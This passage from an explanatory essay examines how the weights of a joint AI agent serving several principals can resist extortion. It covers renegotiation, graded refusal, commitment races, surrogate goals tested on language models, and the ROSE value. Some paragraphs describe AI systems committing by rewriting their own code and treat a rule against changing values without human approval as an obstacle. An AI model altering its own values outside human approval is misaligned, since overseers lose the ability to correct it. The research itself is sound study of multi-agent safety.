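The fixed prices in economic models usually avoid this loss because they are not completely rigid. *Wage Adjustment in Efficient Long-Term Employment Relationships* (Elsby, Gottfries and colleagues, 2024) describes MacLeod and Malcomson's approach, in which the wage changes only when one side would otherwise leave. In Marimon and Rendahl (2016), the new contract makes staying worth exactly as much as leaving. Under a similar rule, B could increase its weight with a real offer from a rival, but not by threatening damage it would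 rather not do.

Elsby and colleagues find that real wages change much more often than this approach predicts. In their own model, a side that insists on renegotiating risks ending the relationship, while changes that both sides accept carry no such risk. Wages in the model change from time to time, which fits the data better, and the starting wage has only limited influence on later ones. If weights behaved the same way, the founders' original bargain would gradually lose its importance.

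A compromise is to fix a range instead of a number. *Agreeing Now to Agree Later* (Hart and Moore 2004) studies contracts that settle some terms now and leave others open. For example, a printer and a paper manufacturer might agree on a price for the first year and negotiate later prices within limits. If A and B agreed to keep both weights between 0.40 and 0.60, A could get the 0.57 it needs in order to stay, but B could also get 0.60 by threatening to destroy half of the compute. A range of 0.45 to 0.55 would reduce B's gain, but A could then get at most 7.74 and would leave. The founders have to choose the range before they know whether the first big demand will come with a real offer or a threat.

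### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Founders can also get the weights wrong. Tirole (2008), in *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts*, points out that thinking through every contingency and the implications of each clause takes effort, so people rely on rules of thumb and leave gaps in their contracts. If the weights can never change, the founders are under more pressure to get everything right at the start. That makes the first negotiation longer and harder, and Critch warned that difficult negotiations are more likely to fail.

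Suppose the founders intend an even split, but an engineer's mistake makes the agent overestimate B's benefit from compute, just as B's lie about its preferences did. The agent then gives B 80 units and A 20. Raising A's weight to two thirds would restore the even split, but if nobody can change the weights, A still gets only 20.

If the weights can change, A's request for a correction is hard to distinguish from an attempt to take more than its share, because both are demands for a weight of 0.67. B also has a strong incentive to say there was no mistake, since it would lose the most from a correction.

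### Why the promise is hard to keep

The principals may be unable to fix the weights permanently, because they can later agree to change them. Maskin and Moore (1999), in *Implementation and Renegotiation*, ask why the parties to a contract shouldn't replace it if they all prefer another outcome. Most earlier work on designing such rules assumed that the parties would not renegotiate, with a few exceptions, including a 1988 article by Hart and Moore.

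Letting the principals change fixed weights by unanimous agreement is not normally a problem. The agent is already on the Pareto frontier, so any change of weights hurts someone, who will object. But if B credibly threatens to destroy half of the compute unless it gets a weight of 0.60, both principals would be better off with the new weights than with the damage. Both would then agree to the change, so weights that can be changed by unanimous agreement don't protect against extortion.

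Penalties have the same weakness. The founders might set the agent to shut down for good if anyone cuts its power, which would leave both principals with 4. But both would then rather restart it. If B expects the restart talks to favour it, B may cut the power on purpose. Maskin and Moore describe a similar case, in which a person deliberately chooses a bad outcome because renegotiation will turn it into the one they like best.

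They show what this does to investment with an example of a seller who can improve a product for a buyer. In round numbers, the product is worth 6 to the buyer without the improvement and 10 with it, and the improvement costs the seller 3. A contract that sets a price of 9.90 and lets the buyer refuse delivery doesn't give the seller enough reason to make the improvement. Only the improved product is worth that price to the buyer, but he can refuse even that and bargain again. If they then split the value evenly, the seller gets 5 with the improvement and 3 without it, a gain of 2 that doesn't cover her cost. Maskin and Moore prove that when both sides are neutral about risk and bargain in this way, no contract can give the seller more than half of the benefit she creates for the buyer.

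A penalty can survive renegotiation if it involves chance. Suppose that when B cuts the power, the agent instantly tosses a coin and gives all 100 units to one principal for good. Each principal expects only 5 from the toss, compared with 7.07 under equal weights. After the toss, the winner has 10 and no reason to reopen the deal. Maskin and Moore use such lotteries as punishments. They work when people dislike risk, or in this case when the frontier is curved. But the coin toss punishes A as much as B, and it fails if the loser can walk away and get 4 alone, because the winner will then give the loser some of the units to stay.

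The two economists disagree about how serious the problem is. They mention in a footnote that one of them has argued elsewhere that fully rational people should be able to commit themselves not to renegotiate, and that the other has published a rebuttal. *Simple Efficient Contracts in Complex Environments* also reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Its contract gives one party the authority to set the terms of trade and the other a permanent option to trade on those terms. An outcome with efficient investment then generally exists, even though the parties can renegotiate, but it is one of several possible outcomes.

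Experiments suggest that contracts can work better than standard theory predicts. In *Can Contracts Solve the Holdup Problem?*, Hoppe and Schmitz had 490 participants play a game in which one side's investment benefited the other. In standard theory, a contract is useless in this situation if the parties can renegotiate it. Yet option contracts, which let one side decide whether to trade at an agreed price, gave significantly better incentives to invest than no contract. This may be because people judge later demands by what the original contract led them to expect. Governments or large companies might not show the same restraint.

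The promise can also be easier to keep if the agent is hard to replace. Even if its software is locked, A and B can scrap it and build another with different weights. Suppose that doing so lowers each one's payoff by 1. If B threatened to destroy half of the compute, A would then accept new weights only if they gave it at least 6 before that loss. B would get at most 8 minus 1, or 7, which is less than the 7.07 it has without making any threat, so it would no longer gain from the extortion.

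The same cost also blocks the change that would have saved the partnership when A's outside option rose to 8. A would need 9 before the cost of rebuilding, which would leave B with 4.36 before the cost and 3.36 after it. B would do better to take 4 and let A go.

### Who may amend the weights

If some changes are worth allowing, the founders have to decide who can approve them. The simplest rule is unanimity. The other principals then cannot reduce a principal's weight by outvoting it, and a threat succeeds only if it persuades every other principal. With two principals, however, the threat has to persuade only A, and A signs if it fears the damage more than the new weights.

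Requiring unanimity also lets any principal block new weights by refusing to sign. Suppose that A, B and C share the 100 units equally, that A receives an offer with a utility of 8, and that B and C will each have a utility of 4 if A leaves. Keeping A takes 64 units, which leaves 36 for the other two. If they took 18 each, both would have a utility of 4.24, slightly more than without A. But C can refuse to sign unless it gets 20. B would then have 16 units and a utility of 4, so it would gain nothing by refusing. New weights are necessary to keep A, but because they need C's signature, C can extort B's share of the benefit. C can also refuse to correct a mistake in its favour in the existing weights.

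Under majority rule, one principal can no longer block a correction. But B and C can vote, without making a threat, to give A nothing and take 50 units each, which raises their utility from 5.77 to 7.07. A can defend itself by withholding its contribution or leaving, much like the taxpayers in Aumann and Kurz's model who destroy their income before the majority can take it. Majority rule therefore gives A a new reason to make threats. B also needs to win over only one other principal, which it can do by frightening C or promising it part of A's share. Requiring a larger majority, such as nine out of ten principals, makes both a lone veto and a small conspiracy harder, but nine principals can still take everything from the tenth.

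The founders could instead leave the decision to an outside arbiter. An arbiter could ask A for written proof of its rival offer, and investigate the claimed mistake without a stake in the answer. But an arbiter that only wants the principals to do well would give in to B's threat for the same reason A would. If B really will destroy half the compute, refusing leaves the two principals with a combined utility of 10, while giving B a weight of 0.60 leaves them with 13.87. To refuse the threat, the arbiter needs instructions to reject changes that are attractive only because of a threat, and it then has to decide what counts as a threat and which baseline to judge it against.

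Giving the arbiter a narrower job would leave less room for pressure. The panel that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on in 2025 can verify whether OpenAI has built AGI, but the contract sets the consequences. An arbiter for a joint agent could similarly certify that A has an offer worth 8, and a clause in the founding agreement could then raise A's weight to 0.57. B would gain nothing by threatening to destroy compute, because no finding of fact would raise B's weight. B might still press for an arbiter of its own choosing, as OpenAI's staff in 2023 demanded new directors as well as Altman's return.

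## Refusing to renegotiate under threat, and what it costs

Fixing the weights permanently blocks honest requests as well as extortion. A more selective policy is to keep the weights negotiable and refuse only proposals that come with a threat. If A has a real offer from a rival, or has found an engineer's mistake, the other principals hear its case. If A threatens damage it wouldn't otherwise want to do, they refuse to discuss the weights. A principal who expects this refusal should see no point in threatening.

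### Who has to refuse

The founders might build the refusal into the joint agent, so that it ignores any request that comes with a threat. A can then demand that B join in amending or replacing the agent. B may well agree, since B would suffer the damage if A carried out the threat. The policy therefore has to bind B as well as the agent. Binding B alone isn't enough either if the agent has the authority to adjust the weights, because an agent that only wants its principals to do well would give in for the same reason a well-meaning arbiter would.

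With more than two principals, an amendment is blocked only if enough of them refuse it. If amendments need unanimity, a single firm principal can block one, but the others share the resulting damage and so have a reason to pressure that principal.

People may also find refusal harder than they expected, as OpenAI's directors apparently did in 2023. Anthropic refused to give in to the Defense Department in 2026 and suffered for it.

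### The 10% calculation

Suppose A can jam B's own machines, as in the example of the Nash rule. A demands that its weight rise from 0.50 to 0.54 and says that otherwise it will leave the joint agent and jam them. If B concedes, B gets 6.46. If B refuses and A is bluffing, the agent keeps its equal weights and B gets 7.07. If B refuses and A acts, B gets 1. When the chance that A acts is p, refusing gives B an average of

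7.07 − 6.07p

This is more than 6.46 only if p is below about 0.10. In a single encounter, B should therefore concede if it thinks there is more than about a 10% chance that A will act, even though acting would take A from 7.07 down to 3.

A smaller demand is even harder to refuse. If A asks for a weight of only 0.51, B loses about 0.14 by conceding, and should give in if it thinks the chance of the damage is more than 2% or 3%. Four demands of that size would bring A to about 0.54.

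A standing policy also affects whether A makes the threat at all. Suppose B deals with many partners in A's position, and all of them know how B responds to threats. Some are deterrable and threaten B only if they expect to gain, while the rest threaten B anyway and carry out the threat whenever B refuses. If B always concedes, everyone threatens and B gets 6.46 each time. If B always refuses, the deterrable partners make no threats and B gets 7.07 with them, but only 1 with the others. B therefore does better on average by refusing only if fewer than about one partner in ten is undeterrable.

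The policy of refusing is hard to follow even when it gives B a better result on average. If 5% of partners are undeterrable, B averages 6.77 by refusing, compared with 6.46 by conceding. But the deterrable partners have stopped making threats, so every threat B still receives comes from someone who will carry it out. Faced with such a threat, B gets 1 by refusing and would get 6.46 by conceding. If the deterrable partners come to believe that B will make exceptions in these cases, they have a reason to start threatening again.

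The limit of one in ten also depends on several assumptions:

- Every deterrable partner would threaten a B who concedes. If only half of them would, the limit falls to about 5%.
- B pays once. If each concession leads to a second demand that costs B as much as the first, the limit rises to about 20%.
- The partners know B's policy and believe it. A secret policy deters nobody.
- B can recognise a threat when it hears one.

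### What kidnappings show about deterrence

Governments that refuse to pay kidnappers are betting that refusal will deter most of them. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, tested this by comparing three groups of countries that differ in how often they make concessions. Their statistical model of kidnapping numbers allows the underlying rate to shift at certain dates. From 2001 to 2013, successful negotiations by terrorists encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. From 1978 to 2013, the increase was 26% to 57%.

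Concessions do seem to invite more threats, but refusal also seems to leave many kidnappers undeterred. If concessions raise the number of kidnappings by 64% to 87%, then more than half of the kidnappings that follow a concession would have happened anyway. In the jammer example, a share that high would make flat refusal much worse for B than conceding.

The United States had a policy of making no concessions, yet it had more kidnapping victims than any other country, 84 since 2001, according to *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (2016), a press release from the University of Texas at Dallas. Sandler explained that terrorist groups kept kidnapping Americans and Britons for publicity. He believed that the American number would have been much higher if the country had paid ransoms. Brandt and colleagues found that casualties among the terrorists generally did not reduce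 kidnappings, which they attributed to the dominance of religious fundamentalists.

The countries in this comparison were not randomly assigned their policies, so those that concede more often may attract kidnappers for other reasons too. The effect also may not be a fixed percentage. *Negotiating with Terrorists* (2019), which covers 1,435 hostage events in 125 countries from 1978 to 2005, found a nonlinear relationship between the share of successful negotiations and later terrorism.

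Principals in a joint agent are probably easier to deter than terrorists. A kidnapper can gain publicity even when nobody pays, whereas A gains only a reputation for carrying out its threats if it jams B's machines. The stakes also differ, since a government that refuses to pay a ransom may lose a citizen's life. The kidnapping figures therefore don't show what share of principals can't be deterred, but they are a reason not to assume that the share is close to zero.

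### Giving in some of the time

If B refuses every unfair demand, a single partner who can't be deterred can do a great deal of damage. B can reduce that damage by rejecting unfair demands often enough to make them unprofitable, but not always.

*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposes accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one. In its example, a four-round game, two players get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they never do. A player who considers 12 each fair should reject 9 for itself and 14 for the opponent, because accepting would teach opponents to ask for it. But it can accept 10 for itself and 11 for the opponent. The opponent would have done better by agreeing to 12 each, so it gains nothing by exaggerating what it considers fair. Both players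 still get more than the 8 they would get if cooperation broke down.

In the jammer case, B could agree to a deal that gives A 49 units of compute and B 42, and leaves 9 idle. A's payoff is then 7, slightly less than the 7.07 it had under equal weights, and B's is 6.48. A has gained nothing from its threat, and B has avoided falling to 1. The deal is weak because both principals can see the idle units and would like to divide them. If they renegotiate and A gets more than one of the nine, it will have gained from its threat.

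A reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested a less wasteful rule, under which each side gets exactly what the other considers its fair share. A would get 7.07, because B thinks equal weights are fair, and B would get 6.46. Another reader objected that A then has no reason to be moderate. A's payoff doesn't depend on what A claims is fair, so a more extreme claim would reduce only B's share. Yudkowsky's version avoids this by making each further step away from fairness slightly worse for the side that demands it. *Cooperative Oracles* formalizes the idea by giving every player a set of outcomes it considers fair.

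A later version, which Yudkowsky explained with the Ultimatum Game, uses chance instead of waste. One player proposes how to split $10, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. A responder who considers $5 each fair accepts an offer of $4 slightly less than five times out of six. The proposer keeps $6 if the offer is accepted, but averages slightly less than $5, so it would do better to propose an even split. The responder still gets $4 most of the time.

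The same method works against the jammer. If B accepts A's demand with probability q, and A acts whenever B refuses, A expects

7.63q + 3(1 − q)

This is no more than the fair 7.07 as long as q is at most about 0.88. If A makes the threat anyway, B gets 6.46 in 88% of cases and 1 in the rest, for an average of 5.81. That is 1.27 less than B would get with equal weights, and 0.66 less than B would get by giving in.

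| B's policy | B's utility with a deterrable partner | B's average utility with an undeterrable partner | Better than always conceding if the undeterrable share is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always concede | 6.46 | 6.46 | – |
| Always refuse | 7.07 | 1 | 10% |
| Concede just under 88% of the time | 7.07 | 5.81 | 48% |

Under graded refusal, B can therefore face almost five times as many undeterrable partners before it would do better to concede every time. However, this calculation assumes that A acts after a refusal. In the Ultimatum Game A has no choice, because the rules leave both players with nothing after a refusal. With the jammer, A can bluff, because it can back down if B refuses and still get 7.07. A bluffer loses nothing by trying and can expect 7.56 under graded refusal, whereas it can't gain by bluffing under flat refusal.

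To deter bluffers as well, B has to make A lose from a refused threat even when A doesn't carry it out. B could announce that it will end the partnership in those cases, which would leave each of them with 4, and lower its rate of acceptance to just under 85%. But once A has backed down, B would rather carry on with 7.07 than leave for 4, so B has to make its own threat believable, just as A did.

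B must also leave the decision to chance only once. If A can repeat its demand after a refusal, the chance that B accepts at least one of two demands is more than 98%. A must also be able to check that B's decision is really random, or A may take a refusal as a sign that B is bargaining harder.

### Threats disguised as changed circumstances

A policy of considering honest proposals gives A a reason to make its threats look honest. Instead of mentioning the jammer, A might say that a rival has offered it a utility of 8. B gets 6 if it agrees to new weights that keep A in the partnership. If B refuses, it gets 4 if the offer is real and 7.07 if A invented it. B should therefore agree whenever it thinks the offer is more than about 35% likely to be real, so a liar can succeed even if almost two thirds of such claims are false.

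Having an arbiter check the offer works well against invented offers, but less well against real circumstances that A has created on purpose. For example, A could sign a contract with the rival that requires A to pay a large penalty if it stays with B. A would then truly prefer to leave, and the arbiter would find nothing false in A's claim.

B could refuse in that case too, on the grounds that A signed the contract in order to influence B. If B ignored how A's incentives arose, it would reward anyone who arranged to have the right ones. But B would have to judge A's motives, and A might have signed because it feared that the joint agent would fail. If B misjudges an honest partner and refuses, B gets 4 instead of 6. A stricter test of honesty therefore protects B from some extortion but makes it refuse more changes worth making.

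### Two stubborn parties

Refusal deters A only if A chooses its policy after considering B's. A could instead commit to its threat and ignore whatever B has announced. If B has also committed to refusing, A jams B's machines, and A ends up with 3 and B with 1.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes how this can turn into a race. He considers agents who judge every action only by its expected consequences, regardless of how the situation came about. Such an agent threatens others when it expects them to give in, and it gives in to threats it believes. Whoever commits first can therefore control the other's behaviour, like a driver in the game of Chicken who has removed the steering wheel. Who counts as first depends on what each side knew about the other when it chose, so an agent can also gain by committing before it learns what the other has done.

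Both sides would be better off if they took time to think before committing. But each fears that the other will commit first if it waits, so they may commit to something they haven't thought through. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its standard. They meet years later and end up at war.

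The disagreement could be small. With the jammer available, the Nash rule gives A 58.2 of the 100 units of compute, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives B 43.2. If A has committed to accept no less than 58.2 and B no less than 43.2, their demands exceed the supply by about 1.4 units. Without some way to deal with small overlaps, they would lose the whole partnership.

Kokotajlo answers several objections. One is that sensible agents would see the disaster coming and choose a better commitment. He replies that the pressure to commit early means they may choose before they are wise enough to see it. Another is that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people today. He replies that an AI system could bind itself much more firmly than a person can, by changing its own code, and that retaliation might do little harm to some systems. He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler,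 threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and suggests it was lucky that she couldn't make that commitment binding. He wasn't certain when he wrote the post that commitment races would be a big problem, but in 2020 he added that he considered the question one of the most important to think about.

Graded refusal is a possible answer, because it removes the advantage of committing first. B accepts A's demand just under 88% of the time whether A committed yesterday or ten years ago, so A would have done better not to make the demand. This works only if A takes B's policy into account. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, points out that B can't be confident that A will, since B itself avoids adjusting its policy to A's so that it can't be exploited. A might reason the same way and make an aggressive demand.

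DiGiovanni doesn't expect aggressive demands to be the norm. A wider range of partners would accept a fair demand, so it is less risky. But an AI system with unusual values might care little about the damage from a conflict, or be very confident that the other side will back down.

He also finds a problem with Yudkowsky's series of ever less fair compromises. A system that cares little about conflict and is confident that the other system will give in prefers not to take part. If it agreed to the procedure, the other would know that they will avoid the worst outcome and could risk asking for more. The other could promise not to raise its demand, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded without the procedure, which is hard to verify.

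A conditional promise doesn't necessarily end the race. In 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflicts between AI systems, gave the example of two systems that each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. If each can verify the other's commitment only after a delay, both may commit before they notice the clash. Each could promise to withdraw its demand if they clash, but the other could exploit that promise by demanding more. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argued that a superintelligent AI could avoid the problem by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Within four days the writer reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument, but still thought the solution might keep a small overlap between two commitments from growing into a disaster.

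### Surrogate goals

Since B can't be sure of deterring every threat, it may also want to limit the damage when a threatener carries one out. One way is to give B's negotiating AI system a surrogate goal, an additional goal that draws threats away from what B really cares about.

Suppose somebody threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking B's business unless B leaves a local market. B could instruct its AI negotiator to give equal weight to preventing the advertisements and preventing that person from burning $100. The threatener can then threaten to burn the money instead, which would cost the same to carry out and is just as likely to make the negotiator give in. But if the negotiator refuses and the threatener burns the money, B's business suffers no harm.

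In the jammer example, B's negotiator could treat a threat by A to burn some of its own compute exactly as it treats a threat to jam, provided that burning the compute would lower A's payoff as much as jamming would. If A leaves and carries out this harmless threat, A still gets 3, but B gets 4 instead of 1. With a negotiator that concedes 88% of the time, B's average against an undeterrable partner rises from 5.81 to 6.17. B still loses the benefits of the partnership when A leaves, so the surrogate goal removes only the damage from jamming.

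A has no reason to object, because its chances of success are unchanged. That is an advantage over flat refusal, which is meant to remove those chances and so is likely to provoke a conflict. B also doesn't have to work out what a fair demand would be. However, A must believe that the negotiator cares about the burned compute. If A is indifferent between the two threats, it might still choose to jam, which B could prevent by making its negotiator slightly less willing to give in to the harmful threat.

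The Center on Long-Term Risk treats surrogate goals as one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how parties bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. Another kind is a renegotiation program, which makes the same demands as the party's original strategy. If the demands are incompatible, the program proposes a less destructive outcome than the planned conflict and accepts that outcome if the other side's program proposes it too. In one version, from 2024, no party ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demand. If A insisted on a weight of 0.54 and B on equal weights, this version would guarantee A at least 7.07 and B at least 6.46.

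Such changes can fail because they make conflict less frightening. If B no longer fears the jammer, it may tell its negotiator to give in less often, and A would then do better to ignore the surrogate goal. The Center therefore expects each side to take part only if doing so doesn't encourage the other to demand more. Surrogate goals also arguably work only if a party adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. A developer could also rule them out by accident. For instance, a strict ban on an AI system changing its own values without human approval would stop it from adopting a surrogate goal if it couldn't reach a human. The Center thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements anyway, though it doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely.

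### Testing surrogate goals on language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) report what they believe are the first experiments on surrogate goals. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy an entry in its online directory. If he refuses, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours about him in the ordinary version, or to burn the same amount of its own money in the surrogate version. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

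The aim was to make a model give in to the surrogate threat exactly as often as it had given in to the ordinary one. The researchers compared four methods:

1. A simple prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
2. Fine-tuning, which is additional training on examples, teaches the model to answer surrogate threats as it would answer ordinary ones.
3. A three-step procedure first asks the model whether the text contains a surrogate threat. If it does, the model rewrites it as the corresponding ordinary threat. A fresh copy of the conversation, with no mention of surrogate goals, then asks the model how to respond.
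4. The last method is the same three-step procedure with a model that has had extra training in the rewriting step.

The three-step procedure uses separate conversations because a model that knows a threat is harmless might be less inclined to give in. If the first two steps work perfectly, the model that decides can't tell whether the threat is harmless, so it has to respond the same way in both cases.

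The researchers sampled 20 answers for each scenario and compared how often the model gave in. Fine-tuning produced the closest match, the three-step procedure was nearly as close, and the simple prompt did much worse. They measured the gap as an average squared difference in probability, so a score of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about 3 percentage points. GPT-3.5 often refused to do the rewriting, so the results for the three-step procedure on that model cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

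A surrogate goal should affect only the response to threats. For example, B would not want its negotiator to campaign against artists who burn banknotes. To test this, the researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which nobody had made a threat but a model could prevent money from burning. The table gives the approximate change in the models' behaviour in these scenarios.

| Method | Match with responses to ordinary threats | Change when nobody makes a threat |
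|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much worse | Just over 5%, or above 10% if the model doesn't write out its reasoning |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three-step procedure | Close second | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |

Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure had little or no effect on scores in general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus score much lower on some of these tests, apparently because it refused to answer more often. GPT-4's scores stayed about the same, but it became far more likely to refuse when the researchers asked whether it agreed with various statements. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step procedure because it has the fewest side effects.

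The models in these tests were already old when the results appeared. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, and newer models may understand the idea from a simple prompt. The researchers also had to shape the models' normal behaviour before testing. In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made a match trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. In the final instructions, the researchers told the models to ignore pointless threats and give in to highly effective ones.

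The experiments also tested only the target of a threat. No threatener could choose between the rumours and the burning money, so the results don't show whether A would accept B's invitation to burn A's own compute. The target could only give in or refuse, but a real principal could also hire guards for its machines. It isn't obvious what the equivalent defence against a threat to burn compute would be. Oesterheld and colleagues see a further difficulty with three parties. If C depends on B's machines, a threat to jam them might bring C into the dispute, while a threat to burn A's compute would give C no reason to intervene.

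## Setting weights by rules that disregard the power to harm

Fixed weights and refusal both protect weights that the principals have already agreed on. The founders also need a rule for choosing those weights, and most of the usual rules favour a principal who can already harm the others when talks begin. Under the Nash rule, A's jammer raises A's weight from 0.50 to 0.54 even if A never switches it on. Anyone who expects the founders to use such a rule has a reason to build a jammer before the talks. A few economists and researchers have therefore looked for rules that reduce or remove the benefit of acquiring new ways to harm others.

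### Fallbacks that each side would really choose

The jammer changes the disagreement point even though A wouldn't want to use it once the talks had failed. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, Appel proposes a disagreement point in which each side does what is best for itself, given what the other does. They then split the gain over that point evenly. For A and B the point is (4, 4), and their weights are equal. This is true even if both have jammers, because neither would gain by using one.

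A pair of actions like this is called a Nash equilibrium. Appel prefers a broader idea, the correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal, such as a traffic light, assigns each side an action, and neither gains by disobeying it as long as the other obeys. Correlated equilibria are also much easier to compute.

The proposal has two faults. First, a game can have many such points. In Chicken, either driver could be the one who swerves, or a signal could choose between them with any odds, and each arrangement gives a different disagreement point.

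The money example shows how much can depend on the choice. A and B earn 100 together or 20 each apart, and A has a button that destroys 20 of B's payoff. If pressing it is free, A is indifferent, so pressing and not pressing both count as best for A, and A's share can be anything from 50 to 60. If pressing costs A a cent, A gets 50. If pressing earns A a cent, A gets slightly more than 60. A could therefore gain 10 by acquiring a slight preference for pressing the button. A reader of Appel's post made the similar point that parties would have a reason to change their preferences before bargaining.

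The other fault appears with three or more parties. Appel would divide the gain according to the Shapley value, which gives each party the average amount it adds to the total when the parties join one at a time, taken over all possible orders. This requires a value for every possible team. But what A and B could earn without C and D depends on whether C and D work together, act separately or fight each other, and Appel found no natural way to decide which to assume.

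### The ROSE value when only one side can act

Appel's later proposal, the ROSE value, starts from a condition called threat resistance. Suppose every party receives buttons that destroy payoffs, and can press them alongside any other action at no loss to itself. Threat resistance requires the bargaining result to stay the same, however destructive the buttons are.

In the simplest case, A decides how to use a machine, and B can do nothing except pay A. Suppose A has three options, with payoffs in dollars.

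| What A does | A gets | B gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a shared job | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Runs its own job | 41 | 10 | 51 |
| Sabotages B | 35 | −40 | −5 |

Under the ROSE value, A runs the shared job and B pays A 11. A ends up with 41, the same as from its own job, and B keeps 49. An extra cent would make A prefer the shared job. Under the CoCo value, A would get 82.50, because sabotage would put it 75 ahead of B.

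Appel proves that the ROSE value is the only rule for this one-sided case that meets five axioms:

1. Each party gets at least what it can guarantee itself.
2. Adding an option that duplicates existing ones changes nothing.
3. The parties reach the largest possible total.
4. Extra options never hurt the party who acts.
5. The rule is threat-resistant.

Appel rejected the fourth axiom for games in general, but it is easier to accept here because B can respond to A's options only by paying.

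The proof builds up A's real situation from a simpler one. With the numbers in the table, it goes like this:

1. Let A choose between the shared job and a "deal" button that gives A 41 and B 49. A can guarantee itself 41. B gets at least 49 whatever A does, as long as B refuses to pay. The two amounts add up to 90, so A and B must get exactly these.
2. Add buttons with which A can destroy any part of either payoff. By threat resistance, nothing changes.
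3. Add A's own job and the sabotage. A could already produce both results by pressing the deal button and destroying something. For its own job, it would destroy 39 of B's payoff. For the sabotage, it would destroy 6 of its own and 89 of B's. The new options are duplicates, so nothing changes.
4. Remove the destructive buttons and the deal button. A has lost options, so it cannot get more than 41. But it can still guarantee itself 41 by running its own job. A therefore gets 41 and B gets the other 49.

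This rule gives little to a party whose only asset is its usefulness. A reader of Appel's post gave the example of a baker who has already baked a loaf and can either hand it over or throw it away. The ROSE value gives the baker one cent. If the baker had phoned before buying a dollar's worth of ingredients, a customer who was sure to want the bread would have agreed to pay $1.01.

A principal that has bought computers that are useless elsewhere could be in the baker's position. It couldn't extort anything by threatening to leave them switched off, but it would get almost nothing for running them. The principals would have to agree on compensation before anyone invested, or the hold-up problem would return.

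### When both sides can act

If both sides have actions to choose from, the rule imagines that one of them moves first. Suppose A does. A commits itself to a plan, knowing that B will respond with whatever is best for B. A can then pay B just enough to do what maximises the total instead. The most that A can extract this way is

S_A = the maximum, over A's plans, of (the largest total B could bring about − the most B could get for itself)

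S_B is the same amount with the roles reversed. When A moves first, A gets S_A, and when B moves first, A gets what is left of the largest total T. The ROSE value averages the two cases, so A gets

½T + ½(S_A − S_B)

This has the same form as the CoCo value, but it compares how much each side can extract instead of how far each can get ahead of the other.

In the money example, if A plans to work with B and leave the button alone, the total is 100 and B's best payoff is 50, so A can extract 50. If A also plans to press the button, the total drops to 80 and B's best payoff to 30, so A can still extract only 50. B can also extract 50 when it moves first. The split therefore stays at 50/50, whereas the CoCo value gave A 60.

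Now suppose pressing the button would earn A 5. If A plans to press it, the total is 85 and B's best payoff is 30, so A can extract 55. When B moves first, it must leave A the 55 that A could get by pressing, so B can extract only 45. A gets 55 and B gets 45. A would still get 55 if the button destroyed 200 of B's payoff, because only A's own gain from pressing matters.

A principal can still profit from a device that benefits it at another's expense. If the device moved 20 from B to A instead of destroying that amount, A would get 70 under both the ROSE value and the CoCo value. Founders who adopt the ROSE value would therefore remove the reward for bombs of this kind but not for devices that steal.

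A could also arrange to gain from destruction. If a friend promised to pay A 15 for pressing the original button, A's share would rise to 65. The friend would never have to pay, because A and B would reach a deal and A would not press the button. To prevent this, the founders would have to disregard such side contracts, and they would again have to judge why A signed one.

### Threats that still work

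The button in this example does the same damage whatever B does. A threat that applies only if B refuses is harder to neutralise. Suppose the side that goes first can name any division of the 100, and the other must accept it or work alone for 20. Without a button, whoever goes first can claim 80, so A gets 80 or 20, for an average of 50. If A can commit to destroying 20 of B's payoff only when B refuses, B will settle for almost nothing. A can then claim almost 100 when it goes first and still gets 20 when B does, for an average of almost 60.

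That is as much as A would get under the CoCo value. But under the ROSE value a more destructive button would gain A nothing more, because 100 is already the most it can claim. If the button destroyed 200 of B's payoff, A would get 150 under the CoCo value and still only 60 under the ROSE value. Appel concludes that the gain from a conditional threat is proportional to what the threatener gets out of it, not to the damage.

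It isn't clear that a rule should block all conditional threats. One reader described an owner whose ability to defend his gold makes stealing it less attractive. The defence is a conditional threat, and a rule that disregarded it would help the thief. Another reader pointed out that conditional threats are hard to tell from conditional rewards, which is the baseline problem again.

Appel, writing as Diffractor, later reported having a different rule that provably avoids the problem with conditional threats, but said that a lot of work remained. Diffractor's later posts, as listed by December 2024, are on other subjects. No peer-reviewed version of the ROSE value has been found.

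### From money to weights

The principals of a joint agent may be unable to settle everything in cash. Appel's method is to invent a currency in which the agent's weights are the exchange rates, apply the ROSE value in that currency, and look for weights that reproduce the division they started from. For two principals who must either agree or take their disagreement payoffs, this condition becomes

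w_A × (M_A − U_A) = w_B × (M_B − U_B)

where M_A is the most A could get without pushing B below its disagreement payoff, and M_B is the same for B. Each principal falls short of its maximum by the same weighted amount.

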